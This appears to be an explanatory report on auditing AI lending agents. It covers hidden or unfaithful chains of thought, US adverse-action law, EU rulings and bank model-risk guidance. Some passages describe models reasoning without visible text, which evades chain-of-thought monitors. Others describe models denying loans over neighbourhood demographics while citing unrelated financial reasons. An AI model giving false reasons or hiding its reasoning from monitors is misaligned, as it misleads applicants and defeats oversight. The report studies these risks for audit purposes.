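# Auditing AI agents in lending and banking when their reasoning is hidden or unfaithful

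## Credit agents, chains of thought and the ways reasoning is hidden

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools over several steps to finish a task. In a bank, the tools may be customer databases, identity checks, or functions that send a payment or pass a case to staff. Banks and lenders use agents in credit decisions, compliance alerts and data operations. The bank or lender (the firm) answers to regulators and customers for the agent's decisions, but it usually buys access to the model from another company (the provider) rather than training it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed build internal workflows on outside models.

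Auditing an agent means establishing afterwards what it did, whether it followed law and policy, and why it made its decisions. Good records can often answer the first two questions, but the third is harder. The obvious evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. However, the firm may not have access to that text, and even if it does, the text may not accurately describe what drove the decision. This matters legally in lending because a US lender that turns down an applicant must tell them the principal reasons.

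### What a lending agent does

The simplest way to use a language model in underwriting is a single call to one model, with no agent. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), a paper on insurance, uses this as a baseline. The model receives the application and a fixed extract from the policy guide, then returns a decision. It looks nothing up and does not check whether the file is complete. It can also miss a policy breach when it has to infer the decisive fact from several others.

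An agent adds the missing steps, and a short prompt can turn a model into one. The lending prompt in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, gives the model the role of an automated underwriting assistant that must approve or refuse a loan and assign a price tier from 1 to 5. One variant also allows the model to first call a tool to request one more piece of information, such as a verification or an extra record.

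Take an invented applicant for a personal loan. She earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,200 a month on existing debts. Her credit history goes back 14 months, and she uses 82% of the limits on her cards. The lender, also invented, has a policy that caps the ratio of monthly debts to monthly income at 43%. A lending agent might handle her application like this:

1. It reads the application, along with standing instructions that list its tools and the form its answer must take.
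2. It calls an income check, which returns $5,000.
3. It pulls her credit file, which returns the debts, the length of the history and the card use.
4. It searches the lender's policy and gets back the passage with the 43% limit.
5. It divides 2,200 by 5,000, gets 44%, and returns "decline", with the ratio as the reason.

For each of these checks, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The firm's software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The firm can therefore control and record each call, even when it can't see what the model wrote between calls.

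A compliance agent works the same way on different material. It might read an alert about a payment, fetch the customer's history, check a sanctions list, and close the alert or escalate it. Other work is more routine. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the bank BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the email and pull the records.

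Agents are common in finance, but few have broad autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used agents, 46% let agents carry out actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to within the coming year. The firms that took part may not be typical of the sector. Worldwide, adoption was at a somewhat earlier stage in April, when the Cambridge Centre put it at 52% of financial firms, more than half of them still running pilots. The trend is towards more autonomy, though. JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that work for hours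 without human intervention, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

For now, an agent usually prepares or recommends a decision and an employee approves it. This approval is of limited use to an audit when the employee bases it on the agent's explanation, because it then depends on that explanation being true.

### The chain of thought and three ways it can be hidden

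A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself before its answer or next action. For the invented applicant, it might read, "Debts over income is 0.44, the limit is 0.43, and the history is also thin, so decline." Firms and providers can check this text for signs of trouble or have another model do so. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, it is typical to have one leading model watch another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given kind of behaviour. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

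The chain of thought also serves as the model's working memory, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and this affects when a model will write one. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a word or part of a word. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to go through the written text, but a model can complete a short series within its layers without writing any of it down.

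Hidden reasoning is reasoning that the firm cannot read, and it comes about in three ways.

The provider may withhold the chain of thought. The model writes it on the provider's machines, and the firm receives only the tool calls and the answer. For the invented applicant, the firm would see an income check, a credit file, a policy search and a refusal with a stated reason, but not the reasoning that connects them. Providers differ in what they return, and the provider may still hold the full text, so access depends partly on what the firm can negotiate.

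The provider may instead return a summary of the chain of thought. The firm can read and file it, but it may be misleading. A summary in the applicant's case could omit the remark about her thin credit history even if everything it included were accurate. The summary may also misreport the chain of thought, which may itself misreport what drove the decision, and the firm can't check for either problem from the summary alone.

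In the remaining case the model never wrote the reasoning down, so no contract can obtain it. The AI Security Institute measured how far models can get this way by giving them mathematics problems and allowing no written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems of about 6 minutes. (The minutes are estimates of difficulty; the model did not take that long.)

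Loan files differ from mathematics problems, but the comparison still raises a concern for lenders. The invented applicant's case needs one division, one comparison and some weighing of two further figures. A model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities can do that without writing out the steps. Routine credit decisions are therefore among the tasks where a model is most likely not to need a chain of thought, and an auditor can infer little from a short or empty one about how many factors went into the outcome. A model would be more likely to write out its reasoning in a long fraud investigation with dozens of dependent steps.

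### Reasoning that the firm can read but that is false

Even a firm that can read the full chain of thought still has to check whether it accurately explains the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what drove the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the agent's stated reason for declining the invented applicant is that her debt-to-income ratio of 44% exceeds the limit of 43%. The figures are correct and the policy contains the rule, so a compliance officer who checked the explanation against the policy would pass it. The firm then takes a copy of her file, lowers the monthly debts to $2,100, which brings the ratio down to 42%, and runs it several times. If the agent still declines every time, the ratio cannot be the only reason for the refusal. Her short credit history or her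 card use may have been enough for the agent to decline her, or something nobody would want to see in a notice, such as the district she lives in. If she believed the explanation, she would reduce her monthly debt payments by $100, apply again and be refused again.

An agent can give an unfaithful explanation without any intent to deceive. A language model asked for reasons generates text that fits the file, the policy and the decision it has already made. Several reasons may fit equally well, and nothing guarantees that the model will give the one that determined the decision.

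*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications. Each model saw two versions of every application, which differed only in the neighbourhood's income relative to the surrounding area and its share of minority residents. The models ran with randomness switched off, so any change in the answer came from those two facts. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications set in mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, and 34.0% of the same applications when the file placed them in matched, mostly White ones. For every denial, the model had to choose from nine standard reason codes, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history and collateral, none of which mentions the neighbourhood. An application denied because of its neighbourhood would therefore come back with a financial reason or the catch-all "other".

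The percentages are weak evidence about current agents, because they come from single calls to models far weaker than those a bank could buy in late 2026, and the menu offered no candid option. But lenders also work from standard lists of reasons, and a model that must choose from such a list will give an acceptable-looking reason regardless of what drove its decision.

There is a further difficulty, which is that "what drove the decision" can mean more than one thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures apply to explanations that pick out some of the inputs as important, as a list of denial reasons does. Write *s* for the probability the model gives to its decision:

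- sufficiency = *s*(full file) − *s*(only the cited inputs), where a low score counts as faithful;
- comprehensiveness = *s*(full file) − *s*(file without the cited inputs), where a high score counts as faithful.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results. Suppose the agent's model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90 on the applicant's full file, 0.86 when it sees only her debt-to-income ratio, and 0.88 when it sees everything except the ratio. Sufficiency is 0.04, which suggests the ratio is a faithful reason, because it is enough to produce the refusal. Comprehensiveness is 0.02, which suggests the ratio is an unfaithful reason, because the refusal hardly depends on it. Both results are correct, because her application had more than one weakness sufficient for refusal and the explanation named only one.

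Shanklin and colleagues conclude that assessing faithfulness involves choices, which evaluators must justify by the purpose the explanation serves. This seems right for denial notices. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the second measure more than the first, because a reason is poor advice if removing it would not change the decision. Readers therefore learn little when a firm calls its agent's explanations "faithful" without naming the test it used.

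### Auditability, auditing and accountability

If an agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, an audit has to start from something else. In their survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class the agent's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". They propose checking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to do this.

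*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, auditing and accountability. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what happened. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking the evidence against policy and assigning responsibility. Accountability is the goal, a state in which an auditor can determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. The paper's central claim is that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable. Auditability alone is not enough, since a firm may keep excellent records that nobody examines.

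The property requires a log to record the details of each action and the steps before the final one. Suppose the log for the invented applicant shows that the agent requested a credit file, but omits the identifier it used and the data that came back. An auditor cannot tell whether the agent read her file or somebody else's. Or suppose the agent first recommended approval, an automatic policy check blocked it, and the agent then returned a refusal. A log with only the last step would show no sign of the blocked recommendation. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, an auditor can find neither compliance nor a violation, however many events the log holds. For example, an auditor cannot check a rule that a named employee must approve every refusal if the log has no place for the employee's name.

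Hidden reasoning does not prevent auditability in this sense, because Nian and colleagues count actions such as tool calls, database queries and approvals as the ones that matter and exclude the model's internal states. A firm with no access to any chain of thought could still show that its agent pulled the right credit file, used the current policy and had the authority to decline. Such records can decide only structural rules, about which step must come before another and who must approve it. They don't establish whether the debt-to-income ratio was the real reason for the refusal, so a refusal could pass every structural check with a false reason attached.

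## What lending law requires a lender to explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age, and requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B and publishes an official interpretation with numbered comments on each rule. Lenders pay close attention to these comments because the Act protects a lender that follows them in good faith.

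According to the CFPB's comment on the regulation's scope, the regulation covers every way of assessing an applicant, from a loan officer's judgment to an automated score. A bank that has an AI agent evaluate applicants therefore owes them the same explanation as a bank that employs a loan officer.

### Which decisions need reasons

Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons for an "adverse action". Under the CFPB's definitions, a lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in substantially the amount or on the terms requested (unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer), closes a credit account or worsens its terms, or turns down a request for a higher limit. Declining a card at the till because the circumstances suggest fraud does not count, so a firm does not have to send a notice when its compliance agent blocks a single purchase on those grounds. It generally does have to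 send one if the agent then closes the card account.

An agent that chats with customers can accidentally create the duty to send a notice. Someone who asks about loan terms has made an inquiry, and the firm owes her no notice. But if the firm evaluates her details, decides it would turn her down and tells her so, it has treated her inquiry as an application. The test is how the lender responds, whatever the customer asked. For example, if she asks a chat agent whether she would qualify for a mortgage, and it checks her record and replies that her bankruptcy rules her out, the firm has refused her credit and must send a notice. An internal policy that the chat agent takes no applications would probably not help, because under the regulation, a lender's actual practices count as well as its stated ones.

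The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days, in which case the lender has 30 more days to answer. If each period runs in full, the applicant receives the reasons 120 days after completing the application. By then the provider may have replaced the model, so the lender should determine and store the reasons when it makes the decision. Businesses with revenue above $1 million have weaker rights and receive written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

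### What counts as an adequate reason

A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

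The lender must give the true reason even when it looks odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if its scoring system rejected someone for that reason, even if the applicant can't see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan. A sensible-looking reason is inadequate if it played no real part in the decision. If the agent declined the invented applicant because of her card use, a notice naming only her debt-to-income ratio would be inaccurate, even though the ratio does exceed the limit.

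Lending law has separate rules for incomplete applications, which matter for agents because tool calls can fail. Suppose an income check times out. If the agent has too little data to decide, the firm can deny the application as incomplete or ask the applicant in writing for the missing information. If the agent has enough data and declines the applicant because of her credit history, the firm must give credit history as the reason, not the incomplete file. Auditors should look closely at denials for incompleteness, because an agent can easily give that reason and a reviewer who sees a gap in the file will tend to accept it.

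Under a second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in the refusal must separately disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must also disclose that it relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit report. The key factors can differ completely from the reasons for the refusal. The key factors behind the invented applicant's score might be her card use and her 14 months of history, while the lender refused her over a debt-to-income ratio that the score does not include. Under the official interpretation, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. An agent that copies the key factors from the credit file into the reasons field has therefore not explained the refusal.

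### Is an agent a scoring system or a judgmental system?

Regulation B divides credit evaluation into two kinds, and its comments on reasons differ slightly between them. To qualify as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, a system must meet four conditions:

- its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period;
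- its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the legitimate business interests of the lender using it;
- they developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods;
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

Every other system is judgmental.

An agent built on a general-purpose language model fails the first condition because the provider trained the model mostly on general text rather than on a sample of past borrowers. It fails the second because the provider did not build the model to assess credit. A lender could try to meet the conditions by training a model further on its own loan outcomes, validating the result statistically and repeating the validation whenever the model changed. Without that work, the agent is a judgmental system even if it makes decisions automatically.

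The same definition also describes a credit scoring system more loosely, as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant". An agent that takes fixed fields and returns a price tier arguably fits that description, even though failing the four conditions makes it a judgmental system. The comment on reasons for scored denials uses the looser term, so a cautious lender should be ready to satisfy both that comment and the one on judgmental systems.

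If the agent is a scoring system, the lender may cite only factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is straightforward for a traditional scorecard, because each factor earns a known number of points, but a language model has no table of points. The interpretation lets lenders choose among methods for picking the reasons, but the two methods it describes compare an applicant's score on each factor with an average, and an agent may not score each factor separately.

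If the agent is a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". This wording implies a human loan officer. Suppose an employee approves the agent's refusals after seeing only a one-line summary about the debt-to-income ratio. A lender could read the wording narrowly and argue that the employee made the decision and reviewed only the ratio, so a notice naming the ratio is accurate by definition.

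That reading is weak. The regulation defines "person" to include a corporation, so the person making the decision can be the bank, and the bank reviewed the file through its agent. The general accuracy requirement also applies to the factors the creditor considered or scored, and the creditor is the lender as a whole. If a signature on a summary were enough, any lender could make a false explanation lawful by showing its staff only the summary.

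Many lenders will use an agent alongside a conventional scorecard. The official interpretation has rules for such combinations, and if the agent supplies the judgmental part, they work out as follows:

| How the lender came to refuse | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The application fails the scorecard | Factors in the scorecard |
| It passes the scorecard, and the agent then declines it | Factors the agent reviewed, even if the scorecard also used them |
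| It lands in a grey band on the scorecard, and the agent then declines it | Both the scorecard and the agent's review |
| It meets a rule that calls for automatic denial | The specific factor in that rule |

The last row gives lenders a reason to keep hard limits out of the model. If ordinary software refuses every application with a ratio above 43% before the agent sees it, the lender knows why it refused the invented applicant. If the agent weighs the same limit along with everything else in her file, the lender has to find out whether the limit affected the decision.

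The duty to give reasons is much the same for scoring and judgmental systems, because the lender must accurately name the principal reasons in both cases. The rules on age differ more. A scoring system that meets the four conditions may use age to predict repayment, provided that it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", which means information with a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. A firm that leaves dates of birth in the files its agent reads therefore also has to check how the agent uses age.

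### The law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Two CFPB circulars used to explain how these duties applied to algorithms. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the agency's position in Circular 2022-03 was that a lender cannot excuse a breach by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate or specific enough.

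Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal covered 67 documents and reflected a new policy against issuing guidance. A summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the agency did not question the content of any of them.

The withdrawal removed some clarity for lenders, but their duties come from the regulation, which has no exception for opaque models or sample forms. A lender still breaks the rule if its agent must pick from a fixed list of denial codes that omits the true reason. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the regulation's text and the Act's purposes both require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model's decision.

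The next change concerned discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule kept the ban on disparate treatment, so a lender still may not treat an applicant less favourably because of a protected characteristic, or use neutral criteria as proxies for such characteristics with the intention of helping or harming a group. The rule did not change the requirements for adverse action notices or record retention, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation,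 points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still has the same wording on accurate reasons.

If anything, the 2026 rule makes the true reason for a refusal more important in federal law. Under the effects test, a challenger could rely on the pattern of outcomes without showing which factor the lender had used or why, but a disparate-treatment claim depends on showing both. In the mortgage experiment described earlier, small models changed their answers when researchers changed a neighbourhood's relative income and its share of minority residents. The CFPB's definitions treat the race of people living around a mortgaged property as a prohibited basis, so a lender whose agent denied loans because of the minority share would be using a prohibited factor rather than a neutral one with uneven effects. NCLC reads the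 new standard as requiring proof that the business intentionally treated people differently. It is less clear how a court would find intent when nobody had instructed the model to discriminate.

*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, challenges the new rule in federal court. The law firm Cooley warns in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that lenders may still be liable for claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act and state fair lending laws. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes, and reports that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that the state's law still applies.

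States can take action over the reasons a lender gives for denials as well as over its lending outcomes. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its denial notices were faulty and its AI underwriting model had discriminatory effects. A lender that operates nationally therefore still needs to check both its stated reasons and its outcomes, despite the change in federal policy.

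### What the lender must keep, and for how long

The applicant sees only the notice, but the lender must also keep the material behind it. The periods in the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* run from the date on which the lender notifies the applicant:

- 25 months for consumer credit;
- 12 months for most business credit;
- at least 60 days for businesses with revenue above $1 million, extended to 12 months if the business asks in writing for the reasons or for the lender to keep the records.

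A lender that knows it is under investigation or has been served with a lawsuit must keep the records until the matter ends. Lenders covered by a separate rule on small-business lending data must keep evidence of compliance with that rule for at least three years, according to the CFPB. But in May 2026 the agency removed denial reasons from the data these lenders report, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Regulators will therefore find those reasons only in the lenders' own files.

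For an agent, the important phrase in the retention rule is "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". It clearly covers the results of tool calls, such as the credit file and verified income. It probably also covers a chain of thought that the firm receives, since the model wrote it while evaluating the application and used it as working memory. The regulation was not written with language models in mind, and a lender could argue that the text is a by-product of the evaluation, but keeping it for 25 months is safer. The rule is harder to apply to reasoning that the provider withholds, because the firm never had it and nothing in section 1002.12 expressly requires the firm to obtain it.

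Two comments relax the rule for computerised lending, but only to a limited extent. Under the first, a lender can keep just the application items it entered into a system if it decides "mechanically", based only on those items. An agent that also searches a policy guide and pulls outside records uses more than those items. Under the second, a lender need not keep a paper copy of a document if it can regenerate all the pertinent information in a timely manner. Retrieving a stored notice meets this condition, but asking the model to explain the refusal again does not, because the model may give different reasons the second time.

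The CFPB's retention rule also covers some of a lender's own compliance checks. If a check counts as a "self-test" under Regulation B, the lender must keep records of the method, the results and any corrective action for 25 months after completing the test. A lender that discovers its agent gives false reasons may therefore have to keep a record of the finding and its response.

### How European law compares

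In the EU, much of the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a solely automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice has explained what this means for credit in two rulings.

The first, SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same logic could apply to an agent whose recommendations employees routinely accept, so the rule could still cover the bank even if an employee nominally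 approves each decision.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

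The invented applicant would learn more under this standard than from a US notice. An American lender could give only "debt-to-income ratio" as its reason, while a European lender would have to explain how it used her figures, and might do so by telling her what level of debt would have led to an approval. To say this truthfully, the lender must know how its agent's decision would change if her debts were different.

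Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects a person, and of the main elements of that decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so in lending it matters most when an employee takes a real part in the decision.

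As passed in 2024, the AI Act would have applied its high-risk duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so applicants probably can't use it until December 2027 either. A revised Consumer Credit Directive fills part of the gap. The national laws under it entitle consumers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, and were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

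### True factors or a transcript of reasoning?

None of these rules requires a lender to give the applicant a transcript of how it reached its decision. In the United States, the official interpretation comes close to ruling out such a requirement. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A chain of thought is largely the "how" and "why" that a lender may omit. The advice to give no more than four reasons also fits only a short list of factors. In Europe, the Court of Justice has held that even a full account of every step would not be an adequate explanation.

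Regulation B requires the lender to list the true factors behind a refusal. The lender must actually have considered or scored each factor it lists, and each must have been a principal reason for the refusal. Records of the agent's actions help mainly with the first requirement. If the agent never pulled the credit file and had no other source for the applicant's credit history, that history cannot have been a reason. If the agent did pull the file, her history could have been a reason, but so could everything else in the file. A chain of thought may suggest which factor mattered most, but like any explanation the model writes about itself, it may not reflect what drove the decision. A complete transcript therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate notice, and a lender can send an accurate one without seeing the reasoning if it has other good evidence of what drove the decision.

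A lender might object that this holds agents to a higher standard than people. When a loan officer writes "high debts" on a file, the bank puts that reason in the notice without investigating whether something else influenced the officer, even though people also give plausible but false reasons. On this view, an agent's stated reasons, recorded at the time of the decision, should be as good as an officer's note.

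The legal wording requires the same accuracy whether a loan officer or an agent makes the decision. But a bank can give an agent the same application 20 times with one figure changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. If such a test shows that the stated reason made no difference, the bank has evidence that its notice may be wrong. Regulation B sets a standard for the reasons but doesn't prescribe a way to verify them, so whether a lender must look for that evidence is an open question.

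Regulation B excuses some faulty notices as "inadvertent errors", but this defence is unlikely to help much when an AI agent gives a false reason. The CFPB defines such an error as a mechanical, electronic or clerical one that the lender can show was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. A plausible but false reason is hard to call a clerical error, because a language model can produce one while working normally. A lender that had never tested its agent's reasons would also struggle to show that it had procedures to avoid the mistake.

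## What bank supervisors expect from the governance of agents

Beyond denial notices, bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls the systems it depends on, including its agents. In the United States, the federal bank supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

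Bank supervisors' established approach to automated decisions is model risk management, in which a bank inventories, validates and monitors the models it relies on and subjects them to independent challenge. In April 2026 the three agencies rewrote their model risk guidance and left out generative and agentic AI. A bank with a lending agent must therefore decide for itself how much of model risk management to apply, and some of those practices suit agents poorly.

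### How model risk management works

The American version began with the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It no longer applies, but it describes validation in more detail than the guidance that replaced it.

A model in the 2011 sense takes in data, turns it into an estimate and reports the result. A typical example is a credit scorecard, which might give an applicant 40 points for ten years of credit history and 5 points for one year, then convert her total into a probability of default. The bank lists the scorecard in its inventory, with enough information for others to understand the risks. Before first use, the bank has the scorecard validated by people who did not build it and have no stake in the result.

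They begin with conceptual soundness, which concerns the design. Under SR 11-7, developers had to explain the mathematics in detail, justify their choice of variables, and show that the data reasonably represented the bank's own customers or market. Validators could then run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and checking that the output moved by a reasonable amount. A large jump suggested an unstable model.

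Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with later events. If the scorecard gave a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 3% of them should default. Back-testing, the strictest form, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

After launch, the bank keeps checking that its data are accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that it logs every change. It also compares the scorecard with other models and studies overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's result. A high override rate often means that the model needs rework.

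All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence, so a validator who finds a flaw but cannot delay the launch does not provide it.

### Which parts need a model that can be inspected and held still

Replacing a scorecard with an agent weakens the review of conceptual soundness more than any other part of validation. A validator can read every line of a scorecard. With an agent built on a bought model, she can read the instructions, the list of tools and the lending policy, but she usually can't examine the model's training data or weights. If the provider withholds the chain of thought, she can't read that either. She can therefore judge the design of what the bank built, but not how the model weighs an applicant's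 debts against the applicant's credit history.

Other checks depend on the model giving the same output for the same input. A scorecard does this, so any change in the score during a sensitivity analysis comes from the input that the validator changed. An agent may approve a file on one run and decline the same file on the next, so a single changed answer may be due to chance.

Back-testing requires a model to stay in use long enough to be judged. Suppose a bank starts using an agent in January 2027 and wants to know how many of the agent's loans default within 18 months. It can't finish counting for the first month's loans until the end of July 2028. By then the provider may have retired the model, and the result would describe an agent that no longer makes decisions. SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons, and a bank could track missed first payments as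 one such measure. These measures don't cover applicants the agent refused, since they have no loan to repay, but scorecards have the same problem.

Change control is now split between the bank and the model provider. The bank can log every edit to the agent's instructions and tools, but it doesn't control the underlying model. If the provider updates the model without changing its name, the bank's log may show no change on the day the agent's decisions shift.

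Banks can still keep an inventory of agents and have them independently challenged, with some adjustment. Each inventory entry has to identify the agent's model version, instructions, tools and policy text, because a change to any of them can alter decisions. An independent team can challenge an agent by studying its behaviour, even if the team can't inspect the agent's internal workings.

Model risk management also has a more basic limit for denial notices, because lending law concerns individual cases. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that in back-testing, "the purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values". An agent could predict defaults well across 10,000 applications, pass every outcomes test, and still give the invented applicant a false reason for her refusal. Good validation results are evidence that the agent makes sound lending decisions overall, but little evidence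 that its stated reasons are accurate.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the OCC announced to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps the core ideas but is less prescriptive. According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies dropped the annual review of each model and the specific duties of boards. They also replaced detailed expectations for bought models, including evidence of how the vendor developed them, with a general practice of understanding and monitoring them.

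The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. In a footnote, the agencies preserve their power to act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

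Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, and the agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that these tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management, and the footnote supports that reading.

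The exclusion means that SR 26-2 can cover some parts of a lending process and not others. A bank might use a hard debt limit, a scorecard and an agent to make the same lending decision. The guidance covers the scorecard as a model, but its definition of a model excludes the hard limit as simple rule-based software, and the footnote excludes the agent. The agent may still matter to the scorecard's validation. If it reads income from payslips and passes the figure to the scorecard, its mistakes become errors in the scorecard's input data.

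An agent might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. Both the 2011 and 2026 definitions require a model to produce "quantitative estimates", and an agent that returns "decline" with a paragraph of reasons arguably doesn't. An agent that assigns a price tier from 1 to 5 is a closer case. A footnote in SR 11-7 addressed this by saying that banks should also subject more qualitative approaches to a rigorous control process.

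The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. Banks therefore lost specialised guidance in two of the areas where they are introducing agents.

In the same bulletin, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

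### The OCC's framework for examiners

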